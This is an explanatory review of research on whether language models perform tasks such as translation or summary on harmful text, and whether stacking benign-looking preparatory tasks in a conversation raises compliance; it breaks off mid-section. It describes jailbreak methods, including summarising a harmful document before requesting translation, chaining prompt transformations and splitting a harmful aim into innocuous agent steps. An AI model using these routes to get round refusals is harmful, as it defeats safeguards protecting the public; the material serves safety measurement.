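# Combining weakly aligned tasks: does stacking benign-looking instructions make language models more likely to process harmful content?

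## What is a weakly aligned task, and how can tasks be combined?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models, which are programs that generate text. The assistants do most of what people ask, but they decline some requests as dangerous, abusive or illegal. A refusal is a response that declines the task. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do something it would refuse if asked directly.

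Whether a model refuses can depend on the task as well as on the content. A model might decline to translate a harmful document but agree to summarise it. A weakly aligned task is one that a model seldom refuses to perform on harmful text, compared with other tasks on the same text ("alignment" means fitting a model's behaviour to what its developers intend). Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* and also asked whether performing such a task first makes a model more likely to perform the others. If it does, a user could get past refusals by stacking harmless-looking instructions, and stacking more of them might work better.

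### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers make a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers after each error. The resulting network can continue almost any passage, including harmful ones, but it is a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions.

Next, in instruction tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, many of them for ordinary language tasks. Fu and colleagues took their task wordings from FLAN, a collection of existing research datasets rewritten as instructions. Other collections contain examples written by people or generated by another model. After this training, the model will usually apply an instruction to whatever text comes with it.

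Developers then train the model for safety, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare alternative responses and the developers adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer. For harmful requests, the preferred response has often been a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) distinguishes two components of a refusal, a short statement of non-compliance and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. According to Fu and colleagues, the safety datasets of 2023 consisted of questions and chat, and included few routine tasks on harmful documents. The training examples of refusing therefore used rather different kinds of prompt from many of the examples of summarising or translating.

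Safety training now covers more than refusal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It relies more on judgement than on fixed rules, and it treats excessive caution as a real drawback because unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". Many developers also run a safety filter, a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. Outside testers of a commercial service can't always tell whether the model or the filter blocked a request.

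### A harmful question and an ordinary task on harmful text

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) classifies a task by its intent, apart from any text the user supplies. One of its examples is "How can I bully a classmate?", which is a harmful request whatever else the prompt contains. "Translate this into French" is harmless on its face, whether the attached text is a recipe or a list of ways to bully people. A model that translates the list is engaged in harmful processing, meaning that it carries out a task on harmful text the user supplied.

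To answer the question, the model has to come up with methods of bullying, whereas the person who wants the translation already has the methods and the model only puts them into French. The French version may still reach readers who could not have used the English one. Developers' policies sometimes follow this distinction. For example, OpenAI's rules of February 2025 let a model transform some restricted content that it may not generate, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

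"Weakly aligned" therefore describes a task relative to other tasks, for a particular model and body of text. The comparison may no longer hold when the developer releases a new version of the model. A model that complies with a weakly aligned task is not necessarily wrong to do so. For example, a moderator who wants a threatening message classified needs a model that will read it.

### Four kinds of combination

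Researchers have studied several quite different things under the heading of combined or "compositional" attacks.

A user can spread the tasks over a conversation. On each turn the model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own answers, so a task it has already performed is part of the input for the next one. In the 2023 design of Fu and colleagues, the model first receives a harmful document with a preparatory task, such as a summary, and then a request for another task on the same document. The researchers measure refusal of the later task. They can add a second preparatory task between the two, or use a different document for the preparation, even a harmless one. Changing the document helps to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of having just complied.

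Tasks can also be combined in a single prompt, as a bundle containing a harmful request and ordinary tasks. In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, Tian and Tandon (2026) call the harmful request the target task and the others auxiliary tasks, so a bundle of size *k* has one target and *k* − 1 auxiliaries. In their design, a second language model then rewrites the bundle as one continuous query. This complicates the measurement because the rewriting can weaken the target. A request for instructions may become a request for a general discussion, which the model might have answered even without the auxiliary tasks.

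A prompt transformation rewrites the harmful request itself, for instance as a paraphrase or inside a fictional scene, so transformations can be combined without adding a second task. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply one transformation, *M*₁, to the original request *p* and a second, *M*₂, to the result, so the model receives *M*₂(*M*₁(*p*)). The order can matter, and the second transformation may erase the first, leaving only one. Bugnot and colleagues therefore check that recognisable traces of both remain in the final prompt, a condition they call completeness.

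The last kind of combination has no openly harmful part. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, study agents, which are models that operate software such as databases and messaging systems. They divide a harmful aim into steps that are each benign in isolation but together achieve the aim. The steps can be spread across separate conversations. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, instead place incomplete fragments in one long input. One fragment may give an action and another its target, and the closing question is neutral. A model that receives all the fragments together could in principle infer the aim and refuse, but a model that receives the steps in separate conversations may never have enough information to do so.

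### Three measures, one set of responses

The task process rate is the share of harmful documents on which a model performs the task instead of refusing. Fu and colleagues measured it in 2023 by checking responses against a list of stock refusal phrases. This method is simple but makes errors in both directions. Chu and colleagues point out that a response may open with an apology, continue with "but", and then deliver the harmful content. The method can mistake such a response for a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) contrasts older models, which refuse in nearly fixed sentences, with newer ones, which vary their wording and give reasons. A refusal that only gives reasons may contain no phrase on the list, so the method can overstate how often a newer model complies.

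The harmful response rate is the share of harmful inputs for which a person, or more often a classifier, judges the model's output to be harmful. A model that reads a hateful text and returns the single word "negative" has performed a sentiment task, but its output is harmless.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the prohibited behaviour, in one attempt or a stated number of attempts. To count as a success here, a response must usually serve the attacker's purpose. Bugnot and colleagues require an unsafe output that also satisfies the intent of the original request. In their long-context study, Fu and colleagues have a judge score each response from 1 to 5 and count only a 5 as a success. A judging rubric in *Red-TTT* (2026) goes further and counts content as useful only if it adds something useful to what the prompt already contained.

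Suppose a tester gives a model ten English texts on how to bully people and asks it to translate each one into French. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the model returned | Responses | Task performed | Output harmful | New help for a bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 2 | No | No | No |
| A French version without the methods | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| A faithful translation | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
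| A faithful translation with added advice | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | **10** | **80%** | **60%** | **10%** |

The task process rate is 80%, counting anything other than a refusal, as is usual, and the harmful response rate is 60%. The attack success rate is 10% when success requires help beyond the supplied text, but it would be 60% if the tester had defined the attacker's goal as simply having the text in French. So a high task process rate in one paper and a low attack success rate in another may reflect much the same behaviour.

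The number of attempts also matters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate, despite its name, counts the goals attackers reach, not the attacks that work. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 10%, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

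That calculation works for a single request but can mislead when applied to an average. For example, two models could each comply with 10% of requests on the first attempt. If every request to the first model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each try, twenty tries raise its rate to 88%. If a tenth of requests to the second model always succeed and the rest never do, its rate is still 10% after twenty tries. The first-attempt average is the same in both cases, so a paper that reports only averages often can't be corrected for unequal numbers of attempts.

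Judges make mistakes too, and perhaps more of them on combined prompts, where there is more text to misread. Suppose the true success rate is 20% for both plain and combined requests, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes in both. If it wrongly passes 5% of failures on plain requests and 15% on combined ones, the reported rates will be 22% and 30%. Judge error alone would account for the eight-point difference.

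### When does a combination compound?

Compounding means that the combined effect is larger than you would predict from the parts' separate effects. Papers often use "synergy", "amplify" or "stronger" for weaker claims, and three tests help distinguish these claims from compounding.

**The combination beats its strongest part.** Bugnot and colleagues call this test "validity" and require a pair of transformations to have a higher attack success rate than either one alone. They call pairs that pass "synergistic", which is too generous, since two unrelated transformations could pass if one works where the other fails. They also compare 132 ordered pairs, so a few may pass by luck.

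**The combination exceeds what the separate effects predict.** Suppose a model always refuses the plain request, but transformation A succeeds on 20% of requests and transformation B on 30%. If the two act independently, the pair fails only when both would have failed, which is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time, so the predicted success rate is 44%. A pair that succeeds on 60% of requests exceeds this prediction. A pair that succeeds on 40% falls short of it, even though it does better than B alone.

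If the plain request already succeeds 10% of the time, the figures for both A and B include those successes. Counting them once lowers the prediction to about 38%, so the pair at 40% now passes. The prediction also assumes that A and B succeed independently, but they may well succeed on the same easy requests. A result close to the prediction is therefore weak evidence either way.

**The gain remains when the number of attempts is equal.** Tian and Tandon test each target with one direct request, then with twenty composed queries at every bundle size from two upwards. After bundles of six tasks, the search has made 101 attempts, against one for the plain request, so some of any gain could come from the extra tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a simple control for such comparisons, which is to send the unaltered request as many times, with enough sampling randomness for the responses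 to vary. To show that the *number* of tasks matters, an experimenter would also have to give the smallest bundle as many tries as the largest. For preparatory tasks, the equivalent control is a conversation with the same number of turns.

A combination must pass both the second and third tests to support a claim of compounding. One that passes only the first may still be useful to an attacker, but the gain could come from having two separate chances of success.

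The tests apply less well to an aim divided into steps. No single step achieves the aim, so there is no strongest part to beat, and the natural comparison is with the undivided request. Extra steps also add chances of failure rather than chances of success, because every step has to succeed. If six independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all six succeed only about 74% of the time. Splitting the aim therefore helps the attacker only if the gain from fewer refusals outweighs the added chances of failure. Each retry of a failed step counts as another attempt.

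## Which tasks will models perform on harmful text, and is that a safety failure?

To tell whether combining tasks makes a model more likely to process harmful text, you need to know how often it performs each task by itself. Fu and colleagues measured this in 2023, and Chu and colleagues measured something close to it in 2026. The two studies seem to disagree about translation, which was the task models refused most in the first study but the one that most often produced harmful output in the second.

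### Baselines from 2023

Fu and colleagues wanted documents that a safety-trained model would refuse to write. They started from the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public test set with questions such as how to commit tax fraud, and used an automated attack to extract answers from two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. This gave them 8,386 answers, of which 6,985 were left after they removed those that were in other languages or very repetitive.

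Thousands of answers to about 500 requests overlap a good deal, so the researchers also built four smaller sets of 1,000 documents each. One covers varied topics, one contains the documents that an automatic toxicity scorer rated highest, and one contains those it rated lowest. The fourth, called Beaver, contains the longest answers labelled as unsafe in BeaverTails, an existing dataset of answers from a model without safety training.

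The model received each document with one of seven instructions or with none. For question answering, another model had generated a question about the document. For case correction, the model had to restore the capitals in a lower-case copy. The table gives Llama 2 7B's task process rates, as percentages, with no earlier turns in the conversation.

| Task | Beaver | Varied topics | Most toxic | Least toxic |
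|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 34.9 | 19.2 | 10.5 | 31.4 |
| Summary | 34.4 | 31.6 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
| No instruction | 32.1 | 17.2 | 7.2 | 24.1 |
| Question answering | 30.4 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 23.6 |
| Case correction | 30.1 | 24.3 | 7.1 | 30.6 |
| Topic classification | 22.7 | 17.0 | 7.1 | 25.4 |
| Predicting the next sentence | 19.2 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 21.2 |
| Translation into Chinese | 7.7 | 10.1 | 2.3 | 19.0 |

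Translation has the lowest rate in every column, although it is nearly tied with question answering on varied topics. Summary has the highest rate in three columns and trails sentiment analysis by half a point in the fourth, a gap well within sampling error for 1,000 documents. Fu and colleagues also report summary as highest and translation as lowest for the larger Llama 2 13B. Their published percentage increases imply baselines of about 26% for summary and 8% for translation on the full set of 6,985 documents.

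Summarisation is "weakly aligned" only in a relative sense, since Llama 2 still refused to summarise about two-thirds of the Beaver documents. On varied topics, the model responded without a refusal to 17% of documents when it received only the document. Asking for a summary raised this to 32%, and asking for a translation lowered it to 10%.

One possible explanation is that Llama 2 learned mostly from English text and was bad at Chinese. In these figures, a refusal caused by poor Chinese would look the same as a refusal on safety grounds. The results for Google's Gemini Pro, which was much better at Chinese, make this less likely to be the full explanation. Fu and colleagues gave it 100 of the varied-topic documents, and it summarised 28 and translated 4, a gap far too wide to be chance. They also tried a few examples on ChatGPT by hand, too few to give a rate.

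Vicuna 7B, ChatGLM2 6B and Falcon 7B performed the tasks on nearly every document, and Fu and colleagues excluded them on the grounds that they were not safety-aligned for this kind of work. The uneven pattern therefore applies only to models that refused at least some of the time. The researchers had to attack Vicuna to get harmful answers, yet it would process nearly any such answer without an attack.

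They also scored how harmful the outputs were. Summaries, case corrections and translations scored highest, as expected of tasks that keep much of the source, and sentiment labels scored low. Of the three high-scoring tasks, Llama 2 guarded only translation, so it was not refusing tasks according to how harmful the output would be.

### Harmful outputs in 2026

Chu and colleagues measured the harmful response rate, so they counted an output only if it was itself harmful. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions in ten categories, kept 50 questions per category and generated five answers to each. OpenAI's Moderation service, a classifier for policy violations, flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers, and these became the test texts. The texts average about 311 tokens (words or parts of words), or a few paragraphs at most. Two people checked a sample of 400 and, after discussing their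 disagreements, labelled all of them harmful.

The study used nine tasks. Translation, polishing and summary depend mainly on the supplied text, while extension, story writing and explanation combine it with what the model already knows. The other three were meant to draw mostly on the model's own knowledge. Two asked for posts about an invented ethnic group, following either the style or the topic of the text, and the third, dissemination, asked for ways to spread the text's contents to the public. Chu and colleagues count all nine as harmless because they classify each task without its text. This is doubtful for dissemination, since it is hard to think of a good reason to want advice on publicizing most of these texts.

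Each of nine models produced 12,213 responses, one for every pairing of text and task. The next table shows the average harmful response rate across the models and a groundedness score from 1 to 5. Another small model assigned this score based on how closely the harmful outputs kept to the supplied text.

| Task | Harmful response rate | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Chinese | 0.512 | 4.94 |
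| Summary | 0.400 | 4.96 |
| Explanation | 0.352 | 4.94 |
| Story writing | 0.325 | 4.75 |
| Polishing | 0.319 | 4.94 |
| Extension | 0.268 | 4.84 |
| Dissemination | 0.145 | 4.65 |
| Posts in the text's style | 0.095 | 3.02 |
| Posts on the text's topic | 0.071 | 3.19 |

The models differed about as much as the tasks did.

| Model | Average harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.448 |
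| Qwen3 | 0.438 |
| Vicuna | 0.432 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.355 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 |
| Gemma | 0.118 |
| Llama 2 | 0.087 |
| Llama 3 | 0.043 |

The newest of these, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, date from late 2025, and later models may behave differently. Neither comes near the low rate of Llama 3, a small open model from 2024. (The published figures for Llama 3 don't quite agree with each other. An average of 0.178 harmful outputs per text over nine tasks implies a rate of about 0.02, not 0.043. It has the lowest rate either way.)

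The Moderation service also judged the outputs. It matched human labels on 81% of a sample of 600 responses, so roughly one label in five was wrong, though this was about as good as any classifier Chu and colleagues tried. With that error rate, the difference between translation and topic writing is large enough to interpret, but the difference between story writing and polishing is too small.

The design is also somewhat circular, because the same service selected the harmful texts and judged the outputs, which for several tasks largely reproduce those texts. A faithful copy of a flagged passage will probably be flagged again, which favours tasks that keep the source intact. This isn't exactly an error, because the output does contain the harmful content.

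### Why did translation change places?

The target language was Chinese in both studies, so that can't be the reason. This leaves the models, the texts and the measure.

Llama 2 7B was tested in both studies. It averaged 0.087 in the 2026 study, so its rates for the nine tasks add up to about 0.78. Extension, explanation, dissemination and style writing account for 0.27 of this, which leaves about 0.52 for the other five tasks, including translation. Llama 2's translation rate was therefore at most 0.52, and probably much lower, while Qwen3 reached 0.956, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.796 and Gemini-3-Pro 0.614. Models that were not in the first study thus account for much of the high average for translation. These totals don't show whether Llama 2 itself still did worse on summary than on translation.

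The two Gemini results also show an increase. Gemini Pro translated 4 of 100 documents in the first study, and Gemini-3-Pro gave harmful translations of 61% of the texts in the second. The difference in measures can't explain this. A model has to translate a text before the translation can be harmful, so the task process rate must be at least as high as the harmful response rate, apart from classifier errors and responses that refuse while repeating the text. At least some newer models therefore translate harmful text much more often than Llama 2 and the first Gemini did.

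The order of the tasks could depend mostly on the measure used. A faithful translation of a hateful post is also hateful, but a summary can be a neutral description, such as a note that the author insults a religious group and calls for a boycott. In an invented example, a model translates 80 of 100 texts and summarises 90, and 95% of the translations and 60% of the summaries are harmful. Its harmful response rate is 76% for translation and 54% for summary, even though it refused translation twice as often. The 2023 and 2026 rankings could both be correct for that model.

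Vicuna shows roughly how far apart the two measures can be. In the first study it performed the tasks on almost every document, but in the second a slightly later version had an average harmful response rate of only 0.432. The comparison is loose because the texts and most of the tasks were different, but it suggests that a model that hardly refuses anything scores about 0.43 on the second study's test. Qwen3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and even Gemini-3-Pro may therefore refuse few requests, and their rates of around 0.4 do not imply that they refused the other 60%.

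The classifier may also miss harmful outputs. In a separate, hand-labelled run, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful translations of essentially all 94 texts in the hate category unless Chu and colleagues told it to check the text first. In the main experiment, the classifier found an average of only 1.3 harmful outputs per hateful text across all nine tasks for the same model. Both figures can be right only if translation accounted for about three-quarters of the model's harmful outputs on hateful texts, compared with about a fifth across all texts. It seems more likely that the classifier undercounted, though a share that high is possible.

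One result counts against the measurement explanation. Fu and colleagues scored their outputs for harm and found that summaries were about as harmful as translations. If summaries lose little of the harm, switching measures should not have moved translation from last place to first. However, they used a different scoring tool, and their texts were largely answers to requests for help with wrongdoing. A good summary of instructions still contains the main steps, whereas a summary of a violent scene can leave out the gore.

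The texts in the two datasets differ more than their similar descriptions suggest. AdvBench requests include making a bomb and writing fake reviews. The ten categories in the 2026 study cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not weapons, fraud or other crime, even though the paper's opening example is a text on how to build a nuclear bomb. Content clearly affects how often models perform the tasks. In 2023, Llama 2 translated 2.3% of the most toxic documents and 19.0% of the least toxic. In 2026, models gave an average of 4.8 harmful outputs out of nine for texts of graphic violence and 0.9 for hateful ones.

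But changing the texts doesn't obviously reorder the tasks. Translation came last in all four of the small sets in 2023, even though the sets are quite different from one another. It also doesn't seem to matter that a model wrote the 2026 texts. Chu and colleagues had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan and compared the 184 that stayed harmful with the originals. For every model, the rewrites and the originals differed by less than 0.1 harmful outputs out of nine.

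The change of models probably explains why the level for translation is so much higher, and the change of measure probably explains a large part of why translation overtook summary. Applying both measures to the same responses would settle the second point without new prompts. Until someone does this, it is wrong to call either task "the" weakly aligned one, because the label depends on the model and on whether you count refusals or harmful outputs.

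### Does it matter if the user already has the text?

Neither study shows that anyone was worse off because a model did what it was asked. Fu and colleagues treat any processing of their documents as a vulnerability. Chu and colleagues base their view on what a morally conscious person would do, which they say is to stop working and report the material.

One objection to calling this a safety failure is that the user supplied the text and so gains little from getting it back in another form. The groundedness scores partly support this: harmful translations, summaries and polished versions all score above 4.9 out of 5, so they add almost nothing to the source. The objection seems unanswerable when the output is a one-word sentiment label.

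Refusing also has drawbacks, because moderators, researchers, police officers and journalists all have ordinary reasons to want a hateful or violent text translated or summarised. The 2026 dataset includes 136 texts in which the speaker describes harming themselves or intending to. Models gave an average of 3.0 harmful outputs out of nine for these. The scoring counts a faithful translation of such a message as harmful, but a relative or a crisis worker might badly need one. Chu and colleagues argue that over-refusal does not arise in their data because the texts are severe violations with no explanatory or educational context. That argument is fair for a targeted threat but less convincing for a message about self-harm. None of the prompts included any information about who was asking or why.

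There are three main replies to the objection, and they are not equally good.

Translation brings the text to new readers, which may be the whole reason for translating a piece of propaganda. "The user already has it" therefore seems to be the wrong test when the output is for somebody else. Still, a chat model's refusal may do little to stop a determined propagandist, because ordinary translation software can do the same job. Polishing is arguably worse than translation because it can make a clumsy text more persuasive without adding new facts, and a groundedness score would not register the improvement.

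The second reply is that some tasks add to the text. A user who asks a model to extend a set of instructions is asking for more instructions, and gains something if the model complies. GPT-4 Turbo gave harmful extensions of 12% of the texts, with a groundedness of 4.94, so it added very little. GPT-5.2 did so for 35%, and its groundedness of 4.14 was the lowest of the nine models on this task. Gemini-3-Pro wrote harmful posts in the style of the text in 41% of cases, with a groundedness of only 1.78, so most of that content was new. This is not visible in the average for style writing, which was 0.095. The people in the posts were invented, which limits the direct harm, and the model that scored groundedness was small. Even so, it makes little sense to describe these outputs as text the user already had.

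Chu and colleagues compare models with professional translators. They cite the code of ethics of an international translators' association, which they read as requiring members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also mention Mehanna, whom a US court convicted of providing material support to Al Qaeda, partly for translating extremist books and videos. The comparison shows that translators can be responsible for what they translate, but it doesn't support refusing every harmful text, because courts and police forces employ translators to work on this kind of material. Mehanna's offence depended on whom the work was for as well as what it said. A human translator usually knows the client, but a chat model often has only the text and one line of instruction.

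The case for calling it a safety failure when a model processes harmful text is weak if the model only labels the text or summarizes it neutrally, and strong if it extends the text or writes new posts. Translation falls in between, and depends mostly on the text and its likely readers. A single rate for "harmless tasks" averages over these differences.

### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI takes a position on this question in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to thezvi's summary, the February 2025 version divides disallowed content into three classes. Prohibited content covers only sexual content involving minors, and models must not transform it even when the user supplies it. Restricted content includes hazardous information and sensitive personal data, and sensitive content includes erotica and gore. Models should comply with requests to transform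 content in either of these two classes.

By that standard, a model makes a mistake if it refuses to translate a gory passage. OpenAI intended this version to cover every reason its models should refuse, so a refusal with no basis in the document would also be an error. The position is close to the objection that the user already has the text. It has limits, though, because the same summary lists rules against encouraging self-harm, facilitating illicit behaviour and directing hateful content at protected groups. A request to translate a hateful post seems to fall under two conflicting rules.

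Chu and colleagues instead define harmful text by OpenAI's usage policies, which govern what customers may do with its services, and by the categories of the Moderation service. A text can break those policies even when, under the Model Spec, the model should still transform it. Some of the behaviour that Chu and colleagues count as a failure is therefore what OpenAI had asked for, at least in early 2025.

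The rules may have changed since then. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI revised the document again in April 2025, and OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would stop publishing a blog post for every update. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI still describes the document as its "formal framework for model behavior". The tested version of GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the February rules are only an approximate guide to what OpenAI wanted from it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude favours judgement over fixed rules, so a model that follows it would presumably weigh a translation's purpose and who might read it.

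Models also may not follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* describes significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do, citing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic. A model that often processes harmful text could be following its developer's policy or departing from it, and which one can't be determined from the rate alone.

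Chu and colleagues call GPT-5.2 measurably less safe than GPT-4 Turbo in their setting. GPT-5.2 gave an average of 3.2 harmful outputs per text over the nine tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo gave 1.9. If you weight each category by its number of texts, about half of the difference comes from the two violence categories, which contain only 15% of the texts. For ordinary violent texts, the average rose from 1.6 with GPT-4 Turbo to 7.3 with GPT-5.2. It fell from 3.7 to 2.8 for sexual content, and fell slightly in two of the three self-harm categories.

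The violence categories cover depictions of death and injury, which would include a lot of fiction and war reporting. The February 2025 rules also let a model transform gore. The tested version of GPT-4 Turbo dates from April 2024, a month before OpenAI first published a Model Spec. A deliberate relaxation of the rules could therefore account for much of the increase on violent texts, although the study cannot test this.

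That explanation works much less well for the remaining self-harm category, which consists of texts that encourage self-harm or give instructions for it. The average rose from 0.8 harmful outputs to 2.9, which accounts for roughly another quarter of the difference between the two models. The content is practical and the person asking may be the person at risk, so it is not reassuring that they supplied the text. Of all the increases in the study, this is the one that can most reasonably be called a safety failure.

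## Does one task on harmful text make the next more likely, and does a second add to it?

The rates so far come from conversations with a single request. Fu and colleagues also tested whether Llama 2 would process a harmful document more readily if the user had first asked for another task on it. It usually did, and a second preparatory task usually raised the rate again. The results also suggest that refusals carry over from one task to the next, which Fu and colleagues mention only in passing.

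### Summary first

In the basic experiment, the model receives a document with a request to summarise it, responds, and then receives the same document with a second task. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B performed the second task on the 1,000 most toxic documents.

| Second task | No preparation (%) | After a summary (%) | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
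| Sentiment analysis | 10.5 | 67.8 | +57.3 | +546% |
| Translation | 2.3 | 21.0 | +18.7 | +813% |
| Case correction | 7.1 | 18.1 | +11.0 | +155% |
| Question answering | 9.4 | 19.9 | +10.5 | +112% |
| Topic classification | 7.1 | 17.6 | +10.5 | +148% |
| Predicting the next sentence | 5.1 | 8.1 | +3.0 | +59% |
| Summary again | 17.4 | 18.8 | +1.4 | +8% |
| No instruction | 7.2 | 8.1 | +0.9 | +13% |

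The paper highlights the 813% increase for translation, which is a rise of 18.7 percentage points from 2.3%. The model translated 23 of the 1,000 documents without preparation and 210 with it, so it still refused 790. The rate for sentiment analysis rose by three times as many percentage points, but its relative increase is smaller because it started higher.

The effect was weaker in the larger Llama 2 13B. On the most toxic documents, its translation rate rose from 5.7% to 11.0%. On the full set of 6,985 documents, its translation rate rose by about 5 points, compared with 22 for the 7B model, and its sentiment analysis rate rose by 20 points, compared with 56. The effects had the same direction in both models for most tasks but differed in size, although Fu and colleagues call the two models' results "essentially identical". They also show an example in which GPT-4 refused to translate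 a document, but translated it when the request for a summary came first.

After a summary, the 7B model's rates for translation, question answering, case correction and topic classification are all slightly above its rate for summarising. It summarised 17.4% of the most toxic documents, and its rates for the four later tasks fall between 17.6% and 21.0%. On the full set, it summarised 26.0%, and its rates for the later tasks fall between 26.1% and 29.2%.

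One simple explanation is that the model usually repeats its first decision, so it does the second task if it agreed to summarise the document and refuses if it didn't. Summarising first would then raise the translation rate mainly because the model agrees to summarise more often than it agrees to translate. This can't fully explain the results, because the rate for sentiment analysis rises much further and the rate for next-sentence prediction hardly rises. Checking this explanation would require knowing how often the model did the second task after refusing the first, which the paper doesn't report.

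### Every task as preparation for every other

Fu and colleagues then tested every ordered pair of tasks on the 1,000 Beaver documents, including each task paired with itself. In the table, each row is a preparatory task and each column is the task that followed. Italics mark the pairs that repeat the same task.

| Preparation | Summary | Translation | Question answering | No instruction | Sentiment | Next sentence | Case | Topic |
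|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 7.7 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 34.9 | 19.2 | 30.1 | 22.7 |
| Summary | *44.8* | 32.8 | 33.3 | 30.9 | 71.6 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 36.6 |
| Sentiment | 47.6 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 30.4 | *44.7* | 25.7 | 35.8 | 38.1 |
| Question answering | 49.9 | 29.1 | *24.6* | 28.0 | 72.3 | 19.8 | 34.8 | 35.4 |
| No instruction | 51.2 | 26.1 | 29.5 | *27.4* | 73.0 | 18.1 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
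| Topic | 48.1 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 71.5 | 21.8 | 34.3 | *20.4* |
| Case | 46.5 | 25.4 | 32.3 | 26.5 | 73.0 | 21.8 | *26.5* | 34.5 |
| Next sentence | 47.3 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 22.3 | 76.5 | *16.5* | 22.7 | 29.9 |
| Translation | 32.0 | *8.6* | 18.4 | 13.8 | 66.3 | 9.3 | 19.1 | 21.3 |

Translating the document first lowers six of the eight rates, and four of the drops are large, such as the one from 32.1% to 13.8% when the document comes with no instruction. If the second request succeeded simply because the model was seeing the document again, any preparatory task should help, including translation. The italic figures, where the user asked for the same task twice, are more direct evidence against that explanation, because the rate fell for five of the eight tasks and barely moved for translation.

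Fu and colleagues conclude that the most weakly aligned tasks are the best preparation for others. This broadly holds, but it depends a lot on the two tasks at the bottom of the table, next-sentence prediction and translation. Averaged over the eight columns, the rate is 26.4% with no preparation and 38.9% after a summary. The next five preparatory tasks average between 35.4% and 36.7%, too close together for their order to mean much. Next-sentence prediction averages 32.2% and translation 23.6%.

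Translation probably does so badly as a first task because the model refuses it 92% of the time, so nearly all conversations that start with it begin with a refusal. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in longer conversations, where inserting a refusal made later compliance less likely.

Gemini Pro's results also suggest that refusals carry over. When Fu and colleagues put all 100 documents through one continuous chat, Gemini summarised 28 and translated 4. When they started a new chat for each document, it summarised 42 and translated 39. The most likely reason it translated so few in the continuous chat is that each refusal made the next one more likely, though the length of the chat may also have mattered.

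The new-chat figures are the proper baselines, and they show no real gap between summary and translation for Gemini. Llama 2 is therefore the only model for which the paper shows a clear gap when each conversation contains a single task. In the 2026 study by Chu and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro gave harmful translations of 61% of texts, and the rise to that figure is also much smaller from 39% than from 4%.

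Sentiment analysis doesn't fit this account. Its rate rises after every preparatory task. It rises from 34.9% to 66.3% even after translation, although the model had just refused to translate most of those documents. One possible reason is that a model that has already called a text harmful may be more likely to add that its sentiment is negative. The list of stock refusal phrases could also be missing refusals that the model words differently in a second turn. Fu and colleagues scored the harmfulness of outputs only for tasks without preparation, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

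### Adding a second task

For the two-task experiment, Fu and colleagues chose summarization followed by sentiment analysis, the two tasks they had ranked as the strongest preparation. On the Beaver documents, the translation rate rose from 7.7% with no preparation to 32.8% after a summary and 50.7% after both tasks. The question-answering rate rose from 30.4% to 33.3% after a summary and was the same after both tasks. The sentiment analysis rate rose from 34.9% to 71.6% after a summary, but was 67.4% after both tasks.

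The other three small sets of documents show more consistent gains. Across all four sets and eight tasks, the second preparatory task raised the rate in 28 of 32 cases, and three of the four exceptions are sentiment analysis. The second task did not raise the rate for question answering on Beaver, but it raised it from 34.5% to 56.3% on the varied-topic documents.

The added effect of the second task is clearest for translation. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show the share of remaining refusals that disappeared at each step.

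| Documents | No preparation | After summary | After summary and sentiment | Refusals removed by first task | Refusals removed by second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic | 2.3% | 21.0% | 36.7% | 19% | 20% |
| Least toxic | 19.0% | 40.9% | 58.2% | 27% | 29% |
| Beaver | 7.7% | 32.8% | 50.7% | 27% | 27% |
| Varied topics | 10.1% | 41.1% | 61.0% | 34% | 34% |

The second task always adds fewer percentage points than the first, but fewer refusals remain by then, and it removes almost exactly the same proportion of them. For translation, then, the effect accumulates at a steady rate over two tasks.

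### Do the two tasks compound?

Fu and colleagues didn't check whether the combined effect exceeds what would be expected from the separate effects, so the expected rates below are a new calculation from their figures. This calculation is possible only for Beaver, the one set with published results for sentiment analysis as the only preparatory task.

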